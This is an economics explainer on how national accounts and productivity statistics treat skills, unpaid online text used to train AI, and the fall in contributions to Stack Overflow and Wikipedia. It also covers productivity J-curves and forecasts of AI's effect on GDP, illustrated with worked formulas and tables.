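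## Can human-capital accounts record the knowledge that people pass to AI?

A gardening blog contains some of what its author knows about plants. If national accounts treated the author's knowledge as an asset, as they treat software, statisticians might be able to record what a developer gains by training a model on the blog. Some countries have tried to value people's skills, or human capital, as an asset, though not because of AI.

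### Why the standard accounts leave skills out

When a student pays for a course, GDP includes the teaching, which statisticians treat as consumed immediately, but the accounts do not record the skill she gains. Smedes, Brathaug and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Labour, Human Capital and Education*. Nobody else can acquire a skill for the student, and she cannot transfer ownership of it, so statisticians do not count it as something produced. The same lectures may also teach one student a great deal and another nothing, just as one buyer of timber may build a house with it and another may burn it.

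The 2025 SNA excludes skills from the standard accounts but discusses them as an extension. The United Nations' draft chapter *Measuring well-being* refers readers to a later chapter on sustainability, which lists human capital beside economic, natural and social capital. In the economic theory behind that list, a country's development is sustainable only if its total real wealth per person does not fall. Anyone who applies this test has to add the value of people's skills to the value of machines, software and data.

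### What a skill costs and what it earns

The American economist John Kendrick valued human capital in the 1970s by what people had spent to create it, including the cost of education and of raising children. Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni later developed the main alternative, which values a person's skills by the present value of her future earnings:

value this year = earnings this year + s × value next year × (1 + g) / (1 + r)

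Here s is the probability that she survives the year, g is the growth rate of earnings, and r is the discount rate, which makes a dollar next year worth less than a dollar today. "Value next year" is the current value of the skills of a similar person one year older. Statisticians calculate these values backwards, one age at a time, starting with people in their last year of work.

Consider a programmer who has two years left to work, earns $50,000 and is certain to survive. Earnings grow by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. A similar programmer in her last year has human capital of $50,000, so the value of the first programmer's skills is

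$50,000 + $50,000 × 1.02 / 1.04 = about $99,000

If AI lowers her second-year earnings by 10 percent, the second term falls from about $49,000 to $44,100, which reduces her human capital by about $4,900. Kendrick's method would show no change, because her education cost the same as before.

The earnings method may not record the loss in time either. It predicts what a 30-year-old will earn at 50 from what similar 50-year-olds earn today, plus a standard rate of growth. If everyone expects AI to halve programmers' pay in five years but their pay has not fallen yet, the account still shows the old value.

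The two methods give very different totals. A 2016 United Nations guide tested both on Canadian data, and Smedes and colleagues report the results.

| Change from the official accounts | Cost method | Earnings method |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +10% | +30% |
| Investment | +76% | +150% |
| Consumption | −7% | −7% |

Consumption falls because spending on education is reclassified as investment. This doesn't change GDP, so the increase in GDP comes from investment that the official accounts did not count as final output. With the earnings method, this investment includes all the extra pay that education is expected to bring, however little the education cost. The guide concluded that such accounts are feasible, but it did not recommend adding human capital to the core accounts, which would be a very large departure from their design.

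Both methods are poorly suited to valuing what people write for strangers. A retired engineer who answers questions about pumps online has no future earnings, so her human capital is zero in an account based on paid work. Jorgenson and Fraumeni's accounts also valued unpaid time at a wage, as household accounts do, but this would give an hour she spends answering questions the same value as an hour she spends resting. Smedes and colleagues distinguish potential human capital, which is everything a person knows, from realised human capital, which is the market value of the part she uses in a job, but a model can learn from what she knows whether or not she uses it in a job.

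### Does training a model transfer a skill?

The engineer can repair a pump just as well after a developer has copied her answers, so her human capital has not fallen and there is no transfer to record. The developer has acquired text she used her skill to produce, but not the skill itself, much like someone who buys a repair manual.

But the skill may become less valuable. Suppose the skills of a country's translators are worth $10 billion, measured by future earnings. A developer then spends $1 billion on data and a translation model. Translators' pay falls, which lowers the value of their skills by $3 billion. A statistician who adds the two changes finds that the country is $2 billion poorer.

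Yet the translators still have their language skills, and the country has gained a model. If translators earn less because customers pay less for the same translations, those customers are $3 billion better off, but no balance sheet records their gain as an asset. The sum also values the developer's asset at what it cost, but the translators' skills at what they will earn. If statisticians instead valued the model by its expected profits, and these were worth $5 billion, the country would appear $2 billion richer with the same people and the same model. If the developer were foreign, the country's accounts would show only the $3 billion loss.

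An account can avoid much of this confusion by separating changes in price from changes in quantity. Smedes and colleagues call for human-capital accounts that divide each year's change into investment, depreciation, growth in the working-age population and revaluation (the change in the value of existing assets). The table applies this breakdown to the translators, assuming their number stays the same and new training exactly offsets ageing.

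| | Translators' skills | Developer's data and model |
|---|---|---|
| Value at start of year | $10.0 billion | $0 |
| Investment | +$0.4 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Depreciation | −$0.4 billion | $0 |
| Revaluation | −$3.0 billion | $0 |
| Value at end of year | $7.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

Revaluation doesn't enter GDP or saving. It works like a fall in house prices, which makes owners poorer without removing any houses. The country has as much translating skill as before, but its price is 30 percent lower, and the account shows which households bore the loss.

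The loss is harder to classify than it appears in the table. When statisticians expect a machine to become obsolete, they spread the loss over its life as depreciation, which, unlike revaluation, reduces net income. One could argue that AI makes skills obsolete in the same way. The case for revaluation is strongest when people can still do the work and only its price has changed.

Evidence that AI has already reduced the value of particular skills is thin. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared programmers' salaries in surveys from 2019 to 2025. The extra pay for knowing a given programming language fell more for junior than for senior programmers in 11 of 17 languages. If each language were a coin toss, juniors would see the larger fall in 11 or more of them about one time in six.

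Even a perfect revaluation entry wouldn't measure the unpaid input. A translator whose work was never online loses as much human capital as one whose translations trained the model, because both sell the same skill. A volunteer whose answers were very useful to the developer may lose none, because she never charged for them.

### A store of knowledge that needs upkeep

People also keep knowledge on public websites. These sites stay useful for years, as an asset does, but they need upkeep. An answer about a 2015 version of a program may be wrong for the current one, and someone has to write a new answer. If people ask a chatbot instead of using these sites, the old answers will remain, but people may stop writing new ones.

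Researchers have studied this most closely at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Han and colleagues note that some of the last models with published training sources, including Meta's LLaMA, were trained on data from its parent network. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Within six months of the release, they were down to about 40,000.

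*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the decline that had already begun. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, and ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. This method, difference-in-differences, attributes to ChatGPT only the part of Stack Overflow's decline that exceeds the change on the other sites.

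By this measure, ChatGPT reduced posts by 15 percent on average over the six months, and by about 25 percent at the end. The true effect was probably larger, because some users of the comparison sites must have switched to ChatGPT too. The estimated fall in questions alone was 10 percent and statistically weaker. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and found that posts fell by roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks.

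Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that posting kept falling after May 2023, though more slowly. Han and colleagues studied 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages and estimate that by November 2025, the number of new questions was about 80 percent below its earlier trend. Their estimate may include the effects of other causes because they had no comparison site, since nearly every programmer in the world could use a chatbot by then. But the languages with the most existing questions lost the most new ones, which is what we would expect if people were leaving for chatbots that had learned from those questions.

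Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers share code and review one another's work. *Coding Alone?* finds that the link between programmers' output and their participation in public discussion has weakened, even when each programmer is compared only with their own past. Contacts with new people and other projects declined less than other contacts.

### Wikipedia has lost readers more clearly than editors

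In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to write encyclopedia articles on the subjects of about 2,200 popular, recently created Wikipedia pages, then compared pages that resembled ChatGPT's version with pages that did not. Among pages up to six months old, the similar pages lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the dissimilar ones after ChatGPT's release. The result for edits was only weakly significant, and there was no clear effect on editing for older pages. Much of the gap in edits arose because editing of the dissimilar pages increased.

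*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examines almost 25 years of edits to English Wikipedia. After ChatGPT's release, edits to pages about policies and governance immediately fell 22 percent relative to article edits, but the long-run trends did not change. Because article edits are the baseline, the study cannot show whether ChatGPT reduced them.

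Search engines may matter more to Wikipedia than chatbots do. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States, but not yet in Germany or France. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions. Visits from search engines to the English versions fell by about 5 percent relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who could see the summaries was probably larger.

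Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers, so a loss of readers could reduce editing later. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), the organisation's former chair, reports that new registrations fell by 36 percent between 2016 and 2025 while edits rose by 37 percent. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". A smaller group of editors doing more can keep the encyclopedia current for years, but each departure then removes a larger share of the editing.

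Not every site has lost contributors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite work by Zhang and co-authors (2026), who found that Reddit discussions gained comments and commenters after Google introduced its summaries. This may be because the summaries often link to Reddit. Reddit also offers company and opinions, which summaries replace poorly.

### Were the lost posts worth anything?

One could argue that the missing Stack Overflow posts are no great loss. Many may have been beginners' questions that were already answered on the site, and a chatbot now answers them faster and more politely.

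Han and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. They used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Easier questions declined mainly in subjects where the site already had plenty of material.

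The number of advanced questions may still have fallen, even though their share rose. If people would have posted 100 questions on the earlier trend, 15 would have been advanced. If 80 of the 100 disappear and 54 percent of the remaining 20 are advanced, only about 11 advanced questions are left. This calculation is rough, because the 80 percent figure covers all 30 languages and the shares cover only Python, but it suggests that the site has lost more than a quarter of its advanced questions and nearly all of its easier ones.

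Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3 percent of posts, so duplicates can't explain much of the fall. They also found that the share of questions readers rated badly did not drop after ChatGPT arrived, as it should have if chatbots were mainly absorbing poor questions. Posts by people with more than 100 earlier posts fell by about 15 percent, compared with 8 percent for first-time posters. Experts cut back mainly on answering, perhaps because a smaller audience makes it less rewarding. Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp fall among newcomers, so it remains unclear which group left first.

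The votes cover only six months, when chatbots were much weaker, while Han and colleagues' grades cover three years. Both results could be right if ChatGPT at first drew away all kinds of questions and later models took most of the easy ones. The grades are also uncertain. When four trained people graded 324 questions as a standard for the language model, all four agreed on only 124.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to value. When a new version of a popular program comes out, thousands of people may need the answer to the same simple question, and no archive contains it yet. But the 50th explanation of how to write a loop in Python adds almost nothing for readers or developers. So the reply is right about many of the missing posts, but it doesn't cover others, including those that kept the site up to date.

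Some of the missing questions have moved to private conversations with chatbots. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, the records of these conversations belong to the chatbot's developer. A programmer who tells a chatbot that its third suggestion worked is supplying information she might once have posted publicly. The developer's data asset may grow while the public store of such information falls behind, which gives the developer an advantage over rivals that can only read the public web. How much this limits the training of future models is a question for forecasts of AI's effects.

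### Is this like using up an oil field?

Firms also use oil, minerals and other natural resources that they did not make. Singh explains that the 2008 rules for national accounts recorded the depletion of these resources under "other changes in volume", outside the accounts of income. The 2025 rules treat it as a cost of production, like depreciation.

Suppose an oil company's value added is $25 million, its equipment loses $5 million of value, and extraction reduces the value of its oil field by $10 million. GDP includes the full $25 million under both the old and new rules. Net domestic product, which is GDP minus the cost of using up assets, includes $20 million under the old rules, which subtract only the equipment's loss of value, and $10 million under the new rules, which also subtract the oil field's. Where the government owns the oil, the United Nations' *Consolidated List of Recommendations*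 would record depletion as the company's cost and then allocate part of it to the government.

The comparison with AI is appealing because an AI developer also earns income from a source that other people own or maintain, and its sales may speed up that source's decline. If they do, a measure that counts the sales but not the decline overstates what the country can keep producing.

Unlike oil, text is non-rival, so copying an answer does not use it up. Suppose a forum has 1 million answers that still work, 10% of them go out of date each year, and volunteers write 100,000 new ones. A developer copies the whole forum, and the number of working answers does not change. Then the developer releases a chatbot, and volunteers write only 40,000 answers a year. After one year the forum has 940,000 working answers, and if both rates continue, the number will eventually settle at 400,000. The forum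 declines because it gets less upkeep, so it is more like a road that gets too few repairs than an oil field.

Valuation is another difficulty. Statisticians usually value an oil field by the present value of the income it will yield, a method set out in OECD's *Valuation of natural resources*. In experimental estimates, IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximates depletion more simply, as the extractive industry's entire net profit. Neither method would work for a forum that earns little and charges nobody, and deducting all of an AI company's profit would attribute its engineers' work to the forum. The standard accounts also have no opening value for the volunteers' answers. An extended account could at least count how many answers still work and estimate how many hours it would take to replace the rest.

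Any charge for the loss would also have to fall on releasing a chatbot that draws volunteers away, rather than on copying the forum. A developer that copied the forum but never released a chatbot would have done it no harm, while a rival that trained only on paid, licensed text could draw away just as many volunteers.

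## How does an unpaid input change measured productivity?

A developer can earn money from volunteers' answers even though no account records those answers as an asset. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that measured inputs don't explain, so a free input can look like technical progress. Under other conditions, leaving it out makes technical progress look slower than it was.

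### Growth accounting with one input missing

Suppose an AI industry produces output Y from capital K (chips, buildings and software), labour L and unpaid data D:

Y = A × K^α × L^β × D^γ

A stands for efficiency, and its growth is true TFP growth. The exponents are output elasticities: if α is 0.4, a 1 percent increase in capital raises output by about 0.4 percent. Assume for now that the exponents add up to 1, so that doubling every input doubles output. In terms of growth rates, written g, the equation becomes

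gY = gA + α gK + β gL + γ gD

Rearranging it gives true TFP growth:

gA = gY − α gK − β gL − γ gD

Statisticians can't observe elasticities, so they use each input's share of income instead. In a competitive market, a firm hires labour until another hour adds only as much to sales as it costs in wages, which makes labour's share of income equal to its elasticity. This shortcut fails for unpaid data, whose share of income is zero however much it adds to output. The shares of capital and labour, sK and sL, then add up to 1 by themselves, and a statistician calculates

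measured TFP growth = gY − sK gK − sL gL

Suppose output grows by 10 percent, capital by 8, labour by 2 and data by 20, and the elasticities are 0.4 for capital, 0.4 for labour and 0.2 for data. True TFP growth is

10 − (0.4 × 8) − (0.4 × 2) − (0.2 × 20) = 2.0 percent

What the statistician finds depends on who receives the return on the data, which is a fifth of the value of output. If developers keep it as profit, it counts as capital income, and capital's share rises to 0.6:

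10 − (0.6 × 8) − (0.4 × 2) = 4.4 percent

If competition forces developers to pass it on to customers through lower prices, capital and labour each receive half of the remaining income:

10 − (0.5 × 8) − (0.5 × 2) = 5.0 percent

### When the error changes sign

Subtracting true from measured TFP growth gives a simple formula for the error:

error = γ × (gD − gM)

Here gM is the growth rate of whichever measured inputs take over data's share of the weights. If capital takes the whole share, gM is 8 percent and the error is 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points. If capital and labour split it evenly, gM is 5 percent and the error is 3.0 points.

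Measured TFP growth is therefore too high when unpaid data grows faster than the inputs that take over its share, and too low when it grows more slowly. In the profit case, the statistician in effect assumes that the data grew by 8 percent, like capital. If it grew by only 3 percent, she overestimates input growth and so underestimates TFP growth. The table keeps true TFP growth at 2.0 percent and varies only the growth of data.

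| Growth of data | Growth of output | Measured TFP growth, developers keep the return | Measured TFP growth, customers get the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| 6% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

When data grows by 6 percent, measured TFP growth is too low if developers keep the return and too high if customers get it.

The sign of the error in measured productivity is also unclear for real AI developers. The research behind Nakamura and colleagues' price index implies that training datasets grow about 2.8-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the value of American AI computing grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. Because computing gets cheaper, its quantity probably grew faster than its value, and perhaps faster than the amount of training text. If it did outpace the text, the error could be small or negative, even though the models would be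 useless without the text.

The formula also depends on the elasticities adding up to 1, which is doubtful when an input is non-rival. A developer that wants to serve twice as many customers with a finished model needs about twice as many chips and staff, but no more text. The elasticities of capital and labour then add up to 1 on their own, and data's elasticity raises the total above 1. With elasticities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the statistician still measures TFP growth of 5.0 percent, but true growth is 1.0 percent. The error is now γ × gD, which is positive whenever data grows. Training a better model fits the original assumption more closely, because doubling the computing without adding text usually improves a model less than doubling both.

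A free input could have an elasticity near zero, because a firm that pays nothing for an input should keep adding it until more of it is useless. This is plausible for one more beginner's tutorial, but less so for the kind of text that developers pay experts to write. The elasticity of 0.2 in the example is only an illustration.

Even a large error in the AI industry's measured TFP growth would hardly affect the national figure yet. Korinek and McKelvey put AI production at a little under 1 percent of American GDP, so an error of 2.4 points in the industry's TFP growth would add about 0.02 points to the country's. By Epoch AI's estimate, official GDP misses about 15 times as much growth because of Nvidia's unrecorded exports.

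### Who receives the return on free data

Suppose the industry's output is worth $100 million, and $20 million of that is the return on unpaid data. The table shows four ways to distribute it.

| Who gets the $20 million | Sales | Capital income | Labour income | Labour share | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, as profit | $100m | $60m | $40m | 40% | 4.4% |
| Customers, through lower prices | $80m | $40m | $40m | 50% | 5.0% |
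| Developers' engineers, through higher pay | $100m | $40m | $60m | 60% | 5.6% |
| Writers, as pay for their work | $100m | $40m | $60m | 60% | 2.0% |

The last row covers developers and writers together, and assumes that statisticians count the writing as an input that grows by 20 percent. The labour share is the same as when engineers get the money, but TFP growth is correct only in this row. Under the 2025 SNA, paying users for permission to record their behaviour would leave the labour share at 40 percent, because the payments are rent, not wages.

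When customers get the return on the unpaid input, the price index determines which industry appears more productive. If the index includes the full fall in AI prices, statisticians count the gain as AI output. If the index omits the fall, an architecture practice that uses AI appears to produce more from the same inputs, so statisticians credit the gain to architecture.

Free chatbots have the same effect, because the practice's accounts show no purchase. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) acknowledges that statisticians may not measure AI use directly as an input, so rising TFP in industries that use AI heavily may show where such measures are missing.

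The American labour share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Outside finance, corporate profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent over the year, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8 percent. The return on free data is far too small to explain this pattern, although it is the pattern we would expect if developers kept that return as profit. A fifth of Korinek and McKelvey's $250 billion is $50 billion, and paying all of it to writers as wages would raise the labour share by only about 0.2 percentage points.

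AI could lower the labour share much more by replacing paid workers. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of firms that use AI to generate marketing material they once bought from freelance writers, designers and voice actors. These firms keep the value of the work, often with no matching rise in wages or employment. Coyle and Poquiz also cite research that links AI patents in a region to a falling labour share there.

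### How economists add nature to productivity statistics

Economists already correct TFP for one unpaid input, natural resources. Brandt, Schreyer and Zipperer (2013), in *Productivity Measurement with Natural Capital*, added oil, gas and minerals to the usual capital and labour. They found that leaving these resources out tends to make productivity growth look too slow in countries where extraction is falling as stocks run down, and sometimes too fast during resource booms. The direction of the error depends on whether extraction grows faster or slower than the other inputs, as in the formula for data.

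Manning and Barbier (2024), in *Natural capital and aggregate income growth*, cite later evidence that omitting nature also distorts comparisons between countries, including the share of the gap in income levels that economists attribute to total factor productivity (TFP).

The latest version of this work, the OECD's *Environmentally Adjusted Multifactor Productivity*, covers 49 countries from 1996 to 2018 and 25 natural inputs, ranging from coal to the protection mangroves give against coastal flooding. The estimates also change because they treat pollution as an unwanted output, which has no counterpart in training data. Natural inputs accounted for about 5.4 percent of output growth in Australia and 3 percent in Chile, so the correction is modest even in countries with large mining industries.

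Each input needs a quantity and a price. When an input has no direct market price, economists use its unit rent, which is the selling price minus the cost of extraction. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $45 to extract, its unit rent is $25. A country that extracts 4 million barrels has an oil input worth $100 million. If total income is $1 billion, growth in the oil input gets a weight of 0.1.

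To do the same for training data, statisticians would need to know how much unpaid text and feedback developers use each year, after removing duplicates. Developers rarely disclose enough for this. To correct the productivity figures of a country or industry, statisticians would also need to know which developers used the text, and where.

The unit rent is harder to find. Oil has a market price as soon as it leaves the ground, but a developer usually doesn't sell the text it collects, so the text's value appears only in the price of a chatbot, mixed with the value of chips and engineering. Subtracting the cost of all other inputs from sales might give the rent for a profitable developer. For OpenAI, whose spending in 2025 was more than twice its revenue, the result would be negative.

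Coyle and Poquiz suggest valuing datasets by their measured effect on a model's performance. They also hope that data exchanges, which China and Britain are trying out, will eventually produce market prices. But they point out that valuing training data is circular, because its value rises when AI services become more valuable, even if the data stays the same. A productivity calculation has to treat this rise as a price change, not as more data.

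Counting data as an input would still not show how much AI depends on it. The OECD warns that growth accounting measures changes, so a country that extracts the same amount of oil every year shows no contribution from oil to growth. Likewise, if developers trained every new model on the same ten trillion words, text would contribute nothing to measured growth.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms also pay to create assets that statisticians don't record. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) uses this to explain why productivity often seems to slow down when an important new technology arrives. To benefit from the technology, firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Statisticians treat most of this spending as an ordinary running cost, although it will help the firms for years.

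Suppose an insurer's staff produce $100 million of insurance services a year. In the second year, a tenth of the staff stop handling claims to redesign the process around an AI system. In the third year, everyone returns to normal work, and the new process raises output to $103 million. Prices and hours stay the same.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance services | $100m | $90m | $103m |
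| Redesign, valued at cost | $0 | $10m | $0 |
| Growth of measured output | – | −10% | +14% |
| Growth of output including the redesign | – | 0% | +3% |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 14 percent. If statisticians had counted the redesign as investment, they would have seen no fall and would have attributed most or all of the 3 percent net gain to the insurer's new asset. On a graph, the gap between measured and corrected productivity growth dips below zero and later rises above it, roughly tracing a J.

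For a whole economy, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, use a formula that can be written as

measured − corrected TFP growth = θ × (measured TFP growth + gK − gI)

where θ is unrecorded investment as a share of total value added, gI is the growth of that investment and gK is the growth of ordinary capital. Suppose θ is 5 percent, measured TFP grows by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent. If unrecorded investment is growing by 30 percent a year, measured TFP growth is 1.25 points too low. If it is shrinking by 10 percent a year, measured TFP growth is 0.75 points too high.

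The J-curve is easy to confuse with the effect of free data, but the two involve different measurement errors. The insurer paid its staff for the redesign, so the labour input includes their hours, but some output is missing in the second year. When a developer trains a model on volunteers' answers, output includes its sales, but the measured inputs leave out the answers. The J-curve error also partly reverses, because measured productivity is too low during the investment and too high afterwards. The error from free data can continue for as long as the data grows faster than the measured inputs.

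The two errors look the same in TFP figures once the investment is finished, because the insurer's new process and the volunteers' answers then both raise output without being counted as inputs. Counting data as an asset, as the 2025 SNA does, reduces only the J-curve error, because it covers only what firms spend.

### Testing the J-curve

Bounfour and colleagues used share prices to look for unrecorded investment. They studied listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020, and estimated how much investors valued each type of asset. If $1 of software raises a company's market value by $1.80, they interpret the extra 80 cents as the value of training and reorganisation that came with the software.

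By this measure, official figures understated American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, with the largest gap in 2019. Most of the gap came from software. The gaps were much smaller in the other four countries. Where a country's estimate was statistically weak or too low to imply any unrecorded investment, Bounfour and colleagues used the five-country average instead. They report that setting the unrecorded investment to zero did not change their conclusions.

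The study period ends before ChatGPT's release, so the study doesn't test the J-curve on generative AI. Share prices are also an ambiguous guide to a company's investment, because investors will pay for any source of future profit. A social network's market value may include expected earnings from data that its users supply for free, and this method would count some of that value as investment the company had paid for.

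*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from American factories. It combines Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with records of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants that used more AI were initially less productive, with total factor productivity 1.3 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Another method, meant to separate AI's effect from other differences between plants, gave a loss of about 44 percent. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having staff with the right skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical.

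Businesses that adopted AI early and survived went on to grow faster on average. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021.

This is a J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to real disruption and only partly to poor measurement. Factories that adopted AI built up stocks of unfinished goods, bought robots and cut jobs. Older plants also abandoned management practices that had worked well, which explains about half of their productivity loss. If a factory produces less because its new system keeps stopping the line, better accounting would not remove the loss. Most of this AI was older predictive technology, such as programs that spot faulty parts, so generative AI may follow a different pattern.

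*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), which uses more recent data, measures companies' investment in AI by how many workers with AI skills they employ. It finds that companies that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the previous decade. According to ITIF, an American technology think tank, companies whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth over the six years to 2024.

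Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to lasting knowledge that employees build up, with AI's help, about how to run their particular company. The J-curve theory describes this kind of asset. However, the correlation between growth and hiring AI specialists could also arise because successful companies hire more of them.

Most firms rent AI instead of building it. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues find that the typical firm has hardly increased its capital per worker while adopting AI, unlike in earlier waves of technology. Statisticians already record the rental fee as an ordinary cost. For firms that rent, any J-curve must therefore come mostly from the time staff spend learning and reorganising. Free training text adds value to the developer's model, not to anything these firms have built.

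### Is AI behind America's faster productivity growth?

The dispute over recent American figures is mostly about labour productivity, or output per hour of work. This measure is available sooner than TFP, but it also rises when workers get more equipment. The research organisation RAND points out that such increases don't always lead to lasting gains in efficiency.

When the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour, it includes the hours of unpaid family workers, such as someone who keeps the books for a relative's shop. It leaves out a forum volunteer's hours because she does not work in the AI developer's business, not because she is unpaid.

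In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve theory, argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had arrived. According to SmarterX, his evidence included productivity growth of 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average, and a downward revision of 403,000 jobs that made output per worker look strong. Ma (2026) described the wider debate in Fortune that month.

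The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that the United States may still be on the falling part of the curve. *AI Productivity Growth and Workflow Redesign* reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo doubts that AI's effects are visible, because measures of employment, inflation and productivity do not consistently show them. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics sees early signs of these effects in the output of information and communication technology.

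Under this theory, slow productivity growth could mean that firms are investing, and fast growth could mean that the investment is paying off, so productivity figures alone can't confirm it. If Brynjolfsson is right that the payoff has begun, the theory also implies that measured TFP growth is now too high, because some of it is the return on assets that firms paid for earlier.

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4 percent higher than a year before. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But the faster growth began almost three years before ChatGPT, and it is only slightly above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises quarterly figures a good deal, and had first put third-quarter growth at 3.6 percent.

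TFP did not grow faster in the years with detailed figures. The table gives the Bureau of Economic Analysis' estimates of how many percentage points each source contributed to average annual growth.

| Source of growth | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Software and research | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Other capital | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.66 | 0.60 |
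| Total | 2.28 | 2.68 |

The economy grew faster after 2021 mainly because people worked more. Software and research, the categories that include most AI development, also contributed about 0.2 percentage points more to growth.

Nine of the 11 industries that use AI most had faster total factor productivity growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. This fits Highfill and Samuels' earlier results, but the Bureau does not claim that AI caused the faster growth. The Bureau suspects that inconsistent housing data affects the figure for real estate, one of the 11 industries. The estimates end in 2024, before most of the growth that Brynjolfsson and his critics disagree about.

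## What does mismeasurement imply for forecasts of AI's economic effect?

Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on the American economy range from about 1 percent of GDP over ten years to more than 30 percent by 2030. Unpaid inputs could lead forecasters to misread past productivity growth, count on free text that will run out, or predict GDP when their readers want to know how well off people will be.

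### Low and high forecasts from the same formula

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one task raises the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to that task's share of GDP. If a task that makes up 1 percent of GDP becomes 30 percent cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.3 percent.

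MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four numbers he multiplies. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 percent of GDP, and within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of them. AI cuts the cost of each by 27 percent, but only on the part that goes to labour, which is 53.5 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports an increase of about 0.55 percent, and an increase in GDP of 1 to 1.5 percent. Acemoglu thinks most studies of AI and productivity test easy, well-defined tasks that are not typical of the economy.

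He also expects firms to adopt AI slowly. In a July 2026 essay, translated in 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that was already 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers got almost no benefit from the technology for the next two decades.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to calculate what three sets of assumptions imply for 2030, without attaching probabilities to them. The table compares these scenarios with Acemoglu's original forecast and a 2024 forecast by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The definitions differ slightly, and the scenarios' cost savings are converted from logarithms.

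| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
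| GDP growth in 2030 | – | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, but the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all tasks instead of 4.6 percent, and saves about twice as much on each. The main disagreement is therefore over how much work AI will do. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. This is much more than the gain in TFP, mostly because the capital stock is also 56 percent larger.

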